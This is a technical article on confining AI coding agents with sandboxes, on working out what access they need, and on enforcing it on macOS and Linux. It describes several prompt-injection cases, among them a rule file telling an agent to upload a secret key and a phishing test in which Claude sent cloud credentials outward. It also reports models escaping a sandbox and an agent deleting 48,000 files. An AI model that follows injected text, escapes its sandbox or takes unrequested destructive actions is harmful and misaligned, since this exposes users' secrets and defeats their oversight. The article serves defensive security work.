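# Sandboxes for coding agents that developers will keep switched on: finding out what an agent needs and enforcing it with little friction

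## Coding agents, approval prompts and sandboxes

A coding agent is a language model that reads and edits code and runs commands in a loop until it has finished a task. Well-known examples are Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and the agents in the code editors Cursor, Visual Studio Code and Zed. Many of them work on the developer's own computer, which is connected to the internet and also holds server keys, cloud account logins and the source code of other projects. By default, an agent has access to all of this, even when it is only repairing a test and needs very little of it.

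Least privilege, an old principle in security engineering, means granting only the access a task requires. Applying it to a coding agent means finding out which files, network destinations, credentials and computing resources the agent needs, and blocking access to everything else without slowing down the people who use it.

### From a request to a running command

Suppose a developer types "fix this failing test". The model cannot run anything itself, because it only takes in and produces text, usually on a provider's servers. A program around the model, called the harness, gives it tools, runs its commands and returns the results. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle. The harness sends the model the developer's request and a list of tools, one of which runs shell commands (the commands a developer would type into a terminal). The model replies with either a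 final answer or a tool call, which is a structured request to run a command. If the reply is a tool call, the harness runs the command on the developer's machine, adds the output to the conversation and sends the conversation back to the model. The cycle repeats, sometimes hundreds of times, until the model replies without a tool call.

Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* gives a typical sequence for fixing a failing test: run the test suite, read the error, search for the relevant source files, read them, edit them, and run the tests again. In the first step alone, the harness starts a shell, the shell starts the test runner, and the test runner may start a compiler, a database or any script that the project's authors put in its configuration.

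Each running program on Linux is a process, and a child process inherits copies of its parent's user and group IDs, according to *credentials(7)*, the Linux manual page on process identity. The kernel, the core of the operating system, uses these IDs to determine which files a process may open. The child also inherits a copy of its parent's environment, a set of named text values where developers often keep access keys (*environ(7)*). When a developer starts the harness, the harness and the processes below it therefore carry the developer's identity, and the kernel treats a command from the agent the same as one from the developer. The agent gets this access through inheritance, without anyone having to decide to grant it.

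The companies that make these tools are open about how much access agents have. Anthropic writes, "If you can do it from the command line, Claude can too." According to the documentation for Conductor, a tool for running coding agents, its agents have the same permissions as the user's account and run without a sandbox, and most users have no problems with this. That may well be right, but it does little to help users who do have problems.

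### Three sources of harm

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* sorts the ways an agent can do damage by where the trouble starts.

It can start with the user, through malice or carelessness. For example, a developer in a hurry might tell the agent to get around an annoying safety check.

Harm can start with the model, when the agent does something destructive that nobody asked for. Fadilpašić (2026), in *'I broke something'*, reported that a Claude Code agent had deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* gives the cause in its title. A junction is a folder entry that leads to a folder elsewhere, so a command meant to empty one folder can empty another. Better models do not clearly remove this kind of risk. Anthropic observes that weaker models misread situations and make obvious errors,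 while stronger ones make fewer mistakes but are better at finding unexpected routes to a goal. Its own models have escaped a sandbox to complete a task.

It can also start with an outside attacker, most typically through prompt injection, which is text placed where an agent will read it and written to make the agent act against its user's interests. In a simple example from Zed, a developer asks an agent to review a stranger's proposed change to an open-source project. The change alters AGENTS.md, a file of standing instructions for agents, to tell the agent to upload a secret key to the attacker's server. The trick can work because the developer's request and the file both reach the model as text, and the model may follow the wrong one. Underhill (2026), in *Azure DevOps Prompt Injection Targets AI Coding Agents*, reported the same weakness in a Microsoft service for managing software projects,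 where hidden text could steer agents to sensitive data using the developer's permissions.

Real cases can fall into more than one category. In February 2026 a researcher at Anthropic tested the company's staff with a phishing email that persuaded a colleague to run a ready-made prompt. Among routine setup steps, the prompt told Claude to read a file of cloud credentials and send the contents to an outside address, and Claude did so in 24 of 25 repetitions. One could blame the attacker, the employee or the model. Training the model to be suspicious helps little here, because the instruction did come from the user. Blocking the agent's access to either the file or the outside address would have prevented the leak, whoever was to blame. This is the best argument for confining agents as well as improving them.

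### Approve every command, or allow everything

Early users had neither kind of limit. Wiesen's *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows* describes the two options that Windows users of Codex had in September 2025. They could approve nearly every command, even those that only read files, or switch on Full Access mode, in which Codex ran everything without approval or restriction. Claude Code also relied on approvals at launch. It could read freely, but every file change, shell command and network connection triggered an approval prompt, which stops the agent until a person allows or refuses the action.

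Most of the commands are harmless, and developers who approve harmless commands all day stop reading them. The prompts were a reasonable idea, since developers can read shell commands and so should be able to judge them, but Anthropic saw this approval fatigue within weeks of the launch. *Implementing a secure sandbox for local agents*, by Betts, Gaitonde and Haugland, reports that the fatigue got worse at Cursor when engineers ran several agents at once and had to switch between their prompts. Users who give up on the prompts end up in what Zed calls "YOLO mode", where the agent may do anything on the machine.

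Even a developer who reads approval prompts carefully may not know what they are approving. A prompt might show the command that runs the test suite, but not what the test runner's scripts will do. Once the developer approves the command, those scripts all run with the developer's full access.

Developers mostly no longer have to choose between approval prompts and full access. According to Anthropic, interactive sessions in current versions of Claude Code start by default, in the terminal and in Visual Studio Code, in a mode where a classifier checks most actions and blocks the risky ones. This mode demands less of the user's attention, but the classifier still evaluates one action at a time, and Anthropic distinguishes it from an isolation boundary. Codex, Zed and Cursor now run the agent's terminal commands inside a sandbox by default.

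### The sandbox as a third option

A sandbox restricts a program, and everything it starts, to the resources that someone has granted. The operating system launches a command with reduced permissions, and every process that the command starts inherits those limits through the same mechanism that caused the trouble. If Codex runs the version-control program git, a package manager or a test runner, those tools work within the same boundary, according to OpenAI's *Sandbox*.

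In the default mode that Wiesen describes, Codex can read files almost anywhere, write only inside the workspace (the project folder where the agent is meant to work) and make no internet connections. Within those limits, the agent can edit the code and rerun the failing test fifty times without a prompt. A prompt appears only when a command needs something outside the boundary. A permitted crossing, whether for one action or permanently, is called an exception. Prompts and sandboxes therefore have different functions. Visual Studio Code's *Understand trust and safety for AI agents* distinguishes whether an action can run without confirmation from which resources the process can access when it runs.

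A sandbox for a coding agent has to limit both files and network connections. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* explains why either limit fails without the other. If the sandbox blocks changes outside the workspace but leaves the network open, a prompt injection cannot damage the rest of the machine. It can still make the agent read the developer's SSH keys, which give access to servers, and send them to an attacker. If the sandbox closes the network but leaves files open, the agent cannot send the keys directly, but it can change a file that a program with network access will later run outside the sandbox.

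File limits alone can't protect every secret, because the agent has to read the project's source code, which many companies consider secret. Several products also let the agent read widely by default, so they rely mainly on the network limit to keep secrets from leaking. Developers should check that this limit is on. In Visual Studio Code, for example, turning on the sandbox does not block outgoing connections by default; that takes a separate setting.

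Some harm remains possible with both limits in place. An agent that can write to the project can also wreck it, so developers still need version control and a copy elsewhere. Anthropic points out that the files the agent reads go to the model's provider even with a sandbox.

### Advisory and enforced controls

A rental company that wants its vans to stay under 60 miles an hour can put a sticker on the dashboard or fit a speed limiter to the engine. The sticker is an advisory control, which works only if the driver chooses to follow it. The limiter is an enforced control, so it works on every driver, even one who doesn't know about the limit.

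Developers can give a coding agent rules in AGENTS.md, such as "never edit files outside this project". Models follow such rules most of the time, and Zed concedes that this is often sufficient. But the rules don't guarantee compliance, and they do very little against prompt injection, because the model may follow the attacker's text instead of the developer's. An operating system can enforce the same rule by refusing the write and returning an error, regardless of what the agent has read or was trying to do.

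Some technical restrictions are not enforced, because programs can get around them. In an early Windows prototype, Wiesen tried to block network access by changing settings that many programs check before they connect. This stopped many tools, but a program could ignore the settings, and some harmless programs would have, so Wiesen called the protection "advisory" and replaced it with firewall rules. Lists of forbidden commands have a similar weakness. Zed supports them and considers them useful guidelines, but a differently worded command can usually produce the same effect, whereas a sandbox restricts the effect itself.

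Approval prompts fall between the two. The pause is enforced, because the harness holds the command back until someone answers, but whether the pause is useful depends on the person answering.

### Kinds of boundary

An operating-system sandbox is the lightest enforced boundary in common use. The machine's own kernel starts a command with fewer rights than the developer has, but the command otherwise works with the developer's usual files and tools.

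A container gives the programs inside it their own files and their own view of the system, but they typically share the host machine's kernel. Docker's *A New Approach for Coding Agent Safety* describes agents that install packages and run code inside a container, with the workspace connected from outside.

A virtual machine is a simulated computer with its own kernel. Anthropic says a dedicated virtual machine offers the strongest separation of the options it compares. A microVM, such as Firecracker, is a virtual machine stripped down to start quickly and use little memory.

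These boundaries also differ in how much of the agent they enclose. Claude Code's built-in sandbox covers shell commands but not the file-editing tools, which have separate permission checks. Running all of Claude Code in a container or virtual machine encloses those tools too.

### Friction

Friction is the time, attention and setup effort that a control requires from developers, plus the work that fails because of it. It matters for security as well as comfort, because developers can easily avoid the control. In the Codex app, full access is one choice in a menu, and a developer who has spent an afternoon struggling with the sandbox may well choose it.

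Interruptions are the most visible problem with approval prompts. Every prompt takes a moment to answer and breaks the developer's concentration. If a prompt appears while the developer is at lunch, the agent does nothing until they return.

The agent's own work can also fail or slow down. Betts and colleagues found that even basic test and build steps often need unexpected privileges, and a naive sandbox blocks these steps. When a command was blocked, Cursor's agents tended to retry it repeatedly without requesting more access. They recovered far better once the developers changed the harness to report which restriction had caused the failure.

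The amount of setup depends on the operating system. On a Mac, the sandboxes in Claude Code, Codex and Cursor work with no preparation. On Linux, Anthropic's instructions from May 2026 call for installing two extra packages and, on recent versions of Ubuntu, changing the system's security configuration. Cursor's sandbox on Windows requires WSL2, which runs Linux inside Windows. If a skipped step prevented Claude Code's sandbox from starting, Claude Code by default displayed a warning and ran commands without the sandbox. Administrators could change a setting to make it refuse to run them instead.

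Finally, some tools stop working. The same instructions list two that are incompatible with Claude Code's sandbox: watchman, which watches files for changes, and docker, which manages containers. Developers can often do without watchman. For docker, Anthropic suggests an exception that lets its commands run outside the sandbox, so teams that depend on docker lose some of the sandbox's protection.

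## Working out what an agent needs

To confine an agent to what it needs, a team must first make an access inventory, a list of the files, network destinations, credentials, services and computing resources that the agent's tasks require. If the list omits something necessary, the agent's work fails and developers start looking for ways to turn the sandbox off. But the sandbox won't protect much if the list includes far more than the agent needs.

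### Four meanings of "need"

When developers say an agent needs some access, they may mean that it has the access, has used it, fails at its task without it, or takes longer without it. An inventory should cover all the access the task fails without. It may also include access that saves time, if the time saved is worth the risk.

An agent has access to everything the operating system would let it reach. In *You better put your Agent in a Sandbox*, Merikan (2026) suggests a quick way to demonstrate this, which is to ask the agent to search every folder it can open and list the credentials it finds, without printing their values. According to Merikan, agents mostly name the common environment variables and a few well-known folders, although they can reach far more.

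A log records the access an agent used, which may be more than the task needed. grith's *Claude Code Attempted 752 /proc/\*/environ Reads* gives an example from March 2026. The company, which is preparing to sell a monitoring product for agents, logged Claude Code and Codex while each added input checks to the same small web service. Both agents did the job correctly, and it took about 20 lines in one file. Codex opened 303 different files and Claude Code opened 2,779, most of them its own plugins and settings. Both also opened .npmrc, a settings file containing an access token for npm, the JavaScript package manager. The task didn't need the token, but npm reads this file whenever it starts, and each agent had run npm once to check the project's dependencies.

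A stricter test is to remove one of the agent's access grants and leave the rest in place. The agent needs that grant for a task if it can no longer pass the task's acceptance tests within the time and money allowed. If it still succeeds but takes longer, the grant only makes the task faster. Whether a grant is needed depends on the task, the agent, the budget and the other grants.

That last dependence causes trouble even in ordinary cases. Suppose an agent has to run tests that use a date library that isn't installed. The agent could download the library from a package registry (the server where package managers get libraries) or copy it from a local cache (a folder of packages left from earlier downloads). If the agent has been granted access to both, the team can remove either grant and the tests still pass, so by the definition the agent needs neither. But the tests fail if the team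 removes both. The agent needs one of the two, so the inventory should record them as alternatives.

The team then has to choose between the cache and the registry. The cache is usually safer, because an agent that can only read a folder can't send anything out through it. The software company VirtusLab calls read-only access to shared caches a common compromise, and its example project also has an offline mode that works without the remote registry. But some tasks still require the registry, such as upgrading the library to a version that nobody has downloaded yet.

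An agent might also find a route that nobody listed, such as another server with the same package. In *Permission Denied*, Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026) found that the reference solutions for 36 of 89 test tasks used outside domains, yet only one task became impossible solely because the allowlist omitted most of those domains. A list of what one solution used can therefore be much longer than a list of what the task needs.

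### What goes into the inventory

Files need separate entries for reading and writing. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* recommends letting an agent read and write in the workspace without approval, while blocking writes elsewhere. The agent should not change configuration files even inside the workspace, according to the guidance, because other programs act on them later, often outside the sandbox. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, describes a sandbox that keeps the folders .git, .agents and .codex read-only within a writable workspace. An agent in this sandbox can't commit its own work to git, so a developer has to do it.

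Reads outside the workspace are easy to overlook. For example, Git lets a developer check out several branches in separate folders, called worktrees, that share one store of metadata. This store can be outside the folder the agent works in, and the setup instructions for Agent Safehouse, a sandbox tool for Macs, include a special grant for it.

An agent's tools have their own needs. A script needs its interpreter, and a package manager usually needs a settings file and a cache. Some sandboxes let a team list these needs for each tool instead of for the whole agent. nono can start git in a separate sandbox that contains only the repository and trusted git settings, and it can give the GitHub token only to GitHub's command-line program. This makes the inventory longer, but a test script then can't reach the token.

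The list of network destinations normally begins with the model's provider, because the harness has to send the conversation there, so the list varies by agent. According to NVIDIA's *Default Policy Reference*, Claude Code works under the unmodified starting policy of OpenShell, the company's sandbox for agents, while OpenCode needs a few additions and Codex needs a complete policy of its own. Package registries, the site that hosts the code, and perhaps documentation sites come next.

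NVIDIA's guidance is to start with an empty or minimal set of credentials and add only what the current task requires. An entry should state what the credential can do as well as where it is, because one registry token might only allow downloading packages while another allows publishing new versions to every customer.

Local services include test databases and MCP (Model Context Protocol) servers, programs that give an agent extra tools through a shared standard. These services can be active without anyone thinking of them. In grith's trace, Claude Code's task was to add input checks to one file, but it started connections to Gmail and Google Calendar at the beginning of the session because the machine's owner had previously set them up.

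Processor time, memory and disk space are amounts, so the team has to measure them. Published figures are scarce. Osaurus' *Sandbox Internals* gives an example configuration with two processors, 2 GB of memory and an 8 GiB disk, but a large test suite could easily exceed that. If memory runs out, the kernel may kill the test runner halfway through, and the agent may look for a bug in the code instead of a lack of memory. Access to a graphics processor is closer to a yes-or-no question, and VSHN's *Sandboxing AI Sessions*, a guide with a complete sandbox profile, has a separate setting for it.

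### Asking developers and reading build files

The easiest way to start is to ask the people who work on the project. They know things that no log contains, such as which database anyone may wipe and which token can publish. But they don't know everything their tools do automatically. In grith's trace, for example, Codex ran the machine's login scripts before every command, and those scripts started a dozen small programs that hardly any developer would think to list.

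Build files list the project's libraries and often the registries that supply them. The configuration for continuous integration (CI) is even more useful. CI builds and tests each proposed change on a fresh machine that has none of the developer's files or logins, so its configuration has to supply nearly everything a build and a test run require.

The CI configuration won't list the agent's own needs or programs that came preinstalled on the CI machine. It can also include more than the agent needs, because many teams use the same service to release their software and list the release keys next to the test settings.

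Wan, Lo and colleagues (2017) point out in *Mining Sandboxes for Linux Containers* that reading code without running it gives an upper bound on what a program can do, whereas watching it run gives a lower bound. Both are bounds on behaviour, though, and an agent may well do things it doesn't need to do.

### Logging a permissive run

An obvious way to find out what an agent needs is to let it work, log every access and turn the log into rules. Researchers call this sandbox mining. *Scaling Up* (2025) describes the process for Android apps. A test generator explores the app, and the mining tool grants access to the sensitive functions that the app called. The sandbox later blocks calls to other sensitive functions.

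Wan and colleagues tried the method on eight popular containers, mostly web servers and databases. They ran test suites on each container and recorded its system calls, the requests that programs make to the kernel. New kinds of call stopped appearing within two minutes. The resulting policies allowed between 66 and 105 system calls, compared with more than 300 under Docker's default policy. Under these policies, 30 typical uses of the containers ran without false alarms.

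Mining a policy is much less promising for a coding agent than for a web server, which does the same few things all day, because an agent writes new programs and runs them. Wan and colleagues installed a web framework on the plain Python container before mining it, because a general-purpose language can potentially make any system call and a policy for the plain container would have been too broad to be useful. An agent with a shell resembles the plain container. Mining should work better on the repetitive parts of the agent's job, such as installing a fixed set of packages and running the tests.

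Several current tools have a version of this. GreyhavenHQ's *Greywall*, a sandbox for command-line agents, has a learning mode that traces the files a command opens and writes a template, which the next run loads automatically. The mode covers only files, and a proxy handles the network. wshoffner.dev's *The Blackwall Between Your AI Agent and Your Filesystem* notes that Greywall collapses the captured files into a reusable profile, which can allow access to files the command never opened.

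An audit mode works slightly differently, since it starts from an existing policy. Microsoft's *Use audit events to create App Control policy rules* describes this mode for App Control, a Windows feature that controls which programs may run. Windows logs each program that the policy would have blocked but lets it run anyway, and administrators can turn the log entries into new rules. During the audit, the policy doesn't disrupt anyone's work, but it doesn't provide any protection either.

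The lack of protection during the logged run matters more for agents than for ordinary programs. If someone has planted a prompt injection in the project, the agent may follow it with full access, and the mining tool will add the attack's actions to the list of permitted behaviour. Wan and colleagues identified the same risk for containers that are malicious from the start. A team that logs a permissive run should use a trusted project and a machine without real credentials.

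A log also records access that the task didn't need, as the .npmrc example showed, and omits access that future tasks will need. Suppose one session in 50 involves changing the database structure. If the team logs 20 sessions, there is about a 67% chance (0.98^20) that none of them includes such a change. For a 95% chance of catching one, the team would have to log 149 sessions. It is quicker to ask a developer which rare jobs exist and run each of them deliberately.

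### Starting closed and recording denials

The alternative is to grant the agent almost nothing at first, then add permissions as denials show what it needs. The developers of nono have moved in this direction. In version 0.50.1 they deprecated the tool's learning mode, which runs commands without a sandbox, and they plan to remove it. They now advise users to run commands inside the sandbox, where nono reports each denial and offers to save new rules.

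VirtusLab describes setting up a Java project in a sandbox that could at first reach only the model's provider. Maven, a Java build tool, therefore failed to download its libraries. The blocked host appeared in both the error message and the proxy log, and the developers added it to the allowlist. Maven still failed, because Java programs ignore the settings that tell other programs to use the proxy. The build worked once the developers passed the proxy's address to Java directly. This second failure looked like another missing permission, and a developer in a hurry might well have opened the whole network to fix it.

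NVIDIA's *Use Policy Advisor* describes how an agent in OpenShell can propose a missing rule, a feature that is off by default. When the sandbox refuses a web request, the agent receives a structured error with the host, program, request type and path. The agent can use these details to propose a narrow rule, such as one that lets GitHub's command-line program update files in a single documentation folder. A developer outside the sandbox approves or rejects the proposal. If the developer rejects it as too broad, the agent receives the reason and can try again.

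The agent may also attach an explanation, but NVIDIA treats the rule itself as what the developer approves. This is sensible, since an agent compromised by prompt injection can still write a convincing explanation.

A denial shows that a program tried something, but not that it needed to. A closed sandbox would also have reported the read of .npmrc, and a team that approves every denial ends up with the same list as a permissive log, but more slowly. Some needs also stay hidden. A program that can't reach its cache may download everything again without reporting a problem, and a test suite that can't find a browser may skip the browser tests and report success. Denials also come one at a time, because a build that stops at the first missing host never tries the second.

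### Removing one permission at a time

Showing directly that an agent needs some form of access requires an experiment. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026) built one in *Aletheia*, though their aim was to detect rule files, such as AGENTS.md, to which an attacker has added instructions. *Aletheia* tests whether the task can succeed without the access that the file requests. Scanning for dangerous operations isn't enough, because honest instructions also involve reading files and contacting servers.

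In the running example, a developer asks the agent to rename the function calculateTotal to calculate_total without changing what it does. The project's rule file tells the agent to upload an archive to an outside machine before finishing. A language model first translates this instruction into typed permissions, each pairing an operation with a resource of the right type. Here, the permissions are to read the archive, run the transfer program, and connect to the outside machine. A checker rejects ill-formed permissions, such as a network connection to a file.

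Aletheia adds these permissions to a fixed baseline, which lets the agent edit the source code and use the ordinary tools. It first runs the task with every permission granted. Then, for each added permission, it restores the project and reruns the task with only that permission missing. With n permissions this takes n + 1 runs, so the example takes four. The agent receives the same instructions in every run, including the malicious one.

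Write C for the full set of grants, C − p for the set rebuilt without permission p, and A(C) for all the operations that C allows. Aletheia classifies p as unnecessary if three conditions hold:

- the result of the full run passes the functional tests;
- the result of the run without p passes the same tests;
- A(C − p) is strictly smaller than A(C).

The last condition deals with overlapping permissions. If the rule file also requests permission to read the whole workspace, removing the permission for the archive doesn't stop the agent from reading it, so a pass wouldn't show whether the agent needs that access.

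When all three conditions hold, one successful run with a permission removed shows that the task can be done without it, whether or not the agent tried to use it. This conclusion depends on the sandbox actually blocking the access and on the tests covering everything the developer cares about. It also applies to only one permission at a time. As with the registry and the cache, an agent with two editing programs can do without either one, but perhaps not without both.

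A failed run proves much less than a successful one, because the agent may have chosen a bad plan or run out of time for reasons unrelated to the missing permission. Shi and colleagues therefore draw no conclusion from failures.

In tests, Aletheia flagged all 314 rule files that contained attacks and 3 of 85 harmless ones, a false-positive rate of 3.5%. Testing a harmless file took 44 seconds and cost $0.22 on average; the paper doesn't report these figures for the attack files.

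This result is impressive for detecting attacks, but it is weaker evidence about building an inventory. Every test used the same renaming task, with a single model and no repeats. Renaming a function needs almost no permissions, so nearly any extra permission is unnecessary. The 82 harmless files that Aletheia didn't flag don't show that their permissions were needed, because Aletheia also raises no flag when the permissions add nothing to the baseline or when the runs fail.

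A team can still use the method for its own list if it reruns the tasks that fail. Suppose an agent completes a task 80% of the time with full access. If the team removes a grant that makes no difference, the agent will still fail 20% of the time, and after a single failed run the team could wrongly conclude that the grant was necessary. The chance of three failures in a row is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%. Across 12 such grants, the chance of wrongly judging at least one necessary falls from 93% with single runs to about 9% if the team requires three failures in a row. The runs must be independent, because three failures during the same registry outage are no more informative than one.

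Repeating a test takes fewer runs than it might seem, because the team can stop at the first pass. But one pass doesn't show that the agent is as reliable as before. If removing a grant cuts the success rate from 80% to 50%, the agent still has an 87.5% chance of passing at least once in three runs. Reliably detecting a drop of that size takes about 40 runs with the grant and 40 without it, which is probably worthwhile only for a grant that is both risky and useful.

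### A worked inventory

Suppose a company runs a web service for booking rehearsal rooms. The backend is in Python and the frontend in JavaScript. The tests use a PostgreSQL database, and some of the libraries come from the company's private package registry.

The team first chooses four typical tasks: fix a backend test, change a frontend form, add a database column, and upgrade a library. The agent succeeds at a task if the existing test suite passes.

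The build files and CI configuration provide a first draft of the list of what the agent needs. They specify the exact version of every library, the address and password of the test database, a registry token and a release key. The team leaves out the release key because none of the four tasks involves a release. The developers add two things that the configuration doesn't mention: they use git worktrees, and the frontend tests need a browser, which is preinstalled on the CI machine.

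Next, the agent attempts all four tasks in a closed sandbox, with made-up data in the database. The log contains several denials. A frontend build tool tried to send usage statistics to its maker, and the build succeeded anyway, so the team leaves that blocked. Npm tried to read the developer's own .npmrc, which contains a token that can publish packages, so the team gives the sandbox a fresh settings file with the registry's address and no token.

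The library upgrade failed because the agent couldn't reach the registry. The other three tasks use versions that the company has already downloaded, so a job outside the sandbox can put them in a cache for the agent to read. The team therefore writes an everyday profile with the cache but no registry access, and an upgrade profile that adds registry access and a token that can only download.

Three grants remain in doubt, and the team removes them one at a time. Without the database, the backend task fails three times, each time with a refused connection. The error matches the missing grant, which is at least as convincing as the number of failures. Without the build cache, the frontend task passes but takes nine minutes instead of two. The team keeps this cache, because no other project uses it and the worst an agent could do is spoil its own builds.

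Without the browser, the frontend task passes on the first attempt, but the test suite skipped every browser test, so the pass doesn't show that the agent can do without a browser. After the team changes the suite to count skipped tests as failures, the task fails three times out of three.

Finally, the team measures memory use while the full test suite runs with the database and browser. It peaks at 3 GB, and the team allows 6 GB to leave room for larger tests.

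| Grant | Limit | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Project files | Read and write, except agent, editor and sandbox settings | The agent edits and tests the code; other programs run the settings files outside the sandbox |
| Git metadata, including the shared worktree store | Read only | The agent consults the project's history; a developer makes the commits |
| Python, Node.js and the test tools | Run and read | All four tasks run code |
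| Browser | Run, with a temporary profile | The frontend tests fail without it |
| Package cache | Read only | Supplies known library versions without a network connection |
| Build cache | Read and write, this project only | Saves about seven minutes per build |
| Model provider | The provider's servers only | The harness can't work without the model |
| Private package registry | Upgrade profile only | New versions are missing from the cache |
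| Registry token | Upgrade profile only; download rights | The registry requires a login |
| Test database | One local database with made-up data | The backend tests fail without it |
| Database password | Valid for the test database only | The database requires a login |
| Processors, memory and disk | 4 processors, 6 GB and 20 GB | Measured peak use plus a margin |
| Graphics processor | None | No task uses one |

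### Keeping the inventory current

The table will be wrong as soon as someone adds a library that needs a new service. VirtusLab recommends storing the sandbox configuration in the project's git repository, so the whole team can share it and see who changed what. Personal preferences go in separate files. The agent gets the network policy as a read-only file, so it can't extend its own permissions.

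The developer whose change creates a new need is usually the best person to update the project's inventory, because they know why the need arose. They can include the update in the same proposed change as the code, so a colleague can review both. A security team is better placed to set company-wide prohibitions. NVIDIA recommends central lists of forbidden files and folders that neither a user's settings nor an approval can override.

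For larger changes, Microsoft's *Plan for Windows Defender Application Control lifecycle policy management* describes a usable routine, although it concerns Windows programs rather than agents. Administrators refine a policy in audit mode until the remaining denials are acceptable, then enforce it on a few machines before the rest, and start again whenever needs change. Switching to a different coding agent or a major new version of the harness should count as such a change.

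Inventories tend to grow because someone adds a missing grant the day it causes a failure, but an unneeded grant causes no failure and can stay for years. VirtusLab warns especially about shared folders that developers add for convenience and later forget. Someone therefore has to look for grants to remove, perhaps every few months. Logs are more useful here than they were at the beginning, because a grant that no session has used for six months is a good candidate for removal. If an annual job turns out to need it, the developer who does that job can restore it and write the reason next to it.

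## Confining commands on the developer's own machine

Once a team knows what access its agent needs, the easiest way to limit it to that access is an operating-system sandbox. The agent still works in the developer's real checkout (the working copy of the project) and uses the compilers, package managers and test tools already on the machine. The sandbox reduces only the permissions of the agent's commands and the processes they start.

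Confining commands on the developer's own machine is the least intrusive kind of sandbox because nobody has to maintain a second environment. Developers don't have to build an image, copy the project or reinstall their tools, and they see the agent's edits in their editor immediately. The agent also runs the tests with the developer's version of Python, so the two usually get the same results.

The operating system checks permissions on the file a command reaches, whatever path the command took. A Claude Code agent deleted 48,000 files by following a junction. If those files were outside its workspace, a sandbox would probably have blocked the deletion, because following a junction doesn't give a command permission to delete the files it leads to.

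The main disadvantage is that the commands still share the developer's kernel, so a kernel flaw can let a program escape. *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) describes a Linux sandbox for agents that isn't meant to stop attacks on kernel flaws. For hostile code from many different customers, Wang and Zheng recommend a microVM. Memory limits are also weaker. Sandlock adds up the memory a program requests, which is good enough to stop a runaway test but not an attacker who knows which requests it doesn't count.

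The other disadvantage is that a bad command damages the real project. Sandlock can optionally hold a command's file changes in a separate layer until the harness accepts or discards them.

### macOS: a new profile for each workspace

Betts and colleagues considered four ways to confine Cursor's commands on a Mac. Apple designed App Sandbox for programs in the Mac App Store, and using it would have required Cursor to sign every program an agent might run. A signature certifies where a program came from. Agents build and modify programs all the time, so Cursor would have been vouching for code it had never seen. Containers would have limited the agent to Linux programs, so they wouldn't have worked for someone building a Mac app. Virtual machines took too long to start and used too much memory.

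That left Seatbelt, a sandboxing mechanism built into macOS. A harness passes a command to a program called sandbox-exec, along with a profile, which is a text file of rules. The rules can allow or deny particular system calls and access to single files or every path that matches a pattern. They apply to the command and all its descendant processes.

Cursor generates the profile at runtime from the workspace's settings, the administrator's settings and .cursorignore, a file in which developers list what the agent shouldn't see. Suppose a developer working on the room-booking service has listed its .env file, which contains passwords, in .cursorignore. The profile for that workspace lets commands change the service's source code but not open .env. When the developer switches to another project, Cursor generates another profile. Cursor can change a rule by editing the profile's text before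 the next command starts.

Apple introduced Seatbelt in 2007 and deprecated it in 2016, which means that Apple advises against using it and could remove it. A sudden removal seems unlikely because Chrome still depends on it. But removal would affect Cursor, Codex, Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Zed, which all use Seatbelt on the Mac, and Betts and colleagues found no good substitute.

### Linux: Landlock, seccomp and bubblewrap

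Linux has no single equivalent of Seatbelt, so harness developers build their sandboxes from several kernel features, and they don't all choose the same ones.

Landlock lets a program give up some of its access without needing administrator rights. The program lists the folders it will read and write, and the kernel then blocks everything else for that program and its child processes. Newer kernels can also restrict network ports and some ways of contacting other processes. Sandlock needs Linux 6.12 or later for the full set of restrictions, and on an older kernel it does not start, instead of silently applying a weaker policy.

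Seccomp filters system calls. It works well for blocking whole types of calls that ordinary development never involves, such as those that load new code into the kernel. It is poorly suited to rules about files, because a system call to open a file contains only the memory address of the file's name, and a seccomp filter can't read the name stored there.

Bubblewrap instead changes what a command can see. It is a small program that starts a command inside namespaces, which are separate views of the system's files, processes and network. The view of the files starts empty. In Zed's simplest example, bubblewrap adds the whole disk as read-only, because otherwise the command couldn't find the program it needs to run. A harness then adds the workspace as writable. According to *Harness Engineering*, Codex also uses bubblewrap to give commands a network view with no outside connection, and now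 keeps Landlock only as a fallback.

Namespaces are also the reason for the extra setup step on Ubuntu, since recent versions don't let bubblewrap create them by default.

Cursor uses Landlock and seccomp directly because none of the existing tools that Betts and colleagues looked at could support .cursorignore. It places the workspace in an overlay filesystem, which can cover files without changing the originals, and covers each ignored file with a copy that Landlock makes unreadable.

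Finding and covering these files is the slowest part of Cursor's Linux sandbox. On a Mac, Seatbelt checks a file's path against the rules when a command tries to open it. On Linux, a seccomp filter can't read the path, so Cursor has to find every ignored file before the command starts. In a project with 200,000 files and one ignored .env, the Linux version has to search the project first, even if the command never opens .env.

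Linux can also make such decisions later, but doing so safely is difficult. Seccomp can pause a system call and pass it to a separate program, called a supervisor, which can look up the file name or network address in the calling program's memory. But another part of the calling program could change the address after the supervisor has approved it. For network connections, Wang and Zheng solve this by having the supervisor copy the address, check the copy and make the connection itself. This adds about 35 microseconds to a short exchange of messages, which is negligible compared with the time a call to a language model takes.

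Sandlock starts quickly because it leaves fixed rules to the kernel and uses the supervisor only where it has to. Wang and Zheng timed echo, a program that prints text, on a six-core Linux workstation. It took about 6 milliseconds in Sandlock, of which Sandlock added about 5. In Docker it took 44 times as long, or roughly a quarter of a second. They put the startup time of bubblewrap and similar tools at about 30 milliseconds.

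If an agent runs 300 commands in a session, starting a new Docker container for each adds nearly 80 seconds in total, while confining each with Sandlock adds 1.5 seconds. But a harness can avoid most of Docker's delay by keeping one container running for the whole session. The model also takes time to choose each command, often several seconds. Startup time is therefore a fairly minor reason to prefer an operating-system sandbox. A better reason is that the agent can use the developer's real tools.

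In the same tests, Redis, a database, handled as many requests after startup in Sandlock as without it, but only about 76% as many in Docker. Redis works mainly in memory, though, so this is weak evidence of how fast a build that opens tens of thousands of files would run. Python, Node.js, make and pytest all ran unmodified in Sandlock once Wang and Zheng had granted them access to their temporary folders.

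### Windows: how Codex got its sandbox

Cursor, Zed and Claude Code have all handled Windows by running their Linux sandboxes in WSL2. This works well for a web service that will run on Linux anyway, but less well for Windows software, because a sandboxed command in WSL2 can't start Windows programs, according to Anthropic's *Sandboxing*. A developer who needs one has to let the command that starts it run outside the sandbox.

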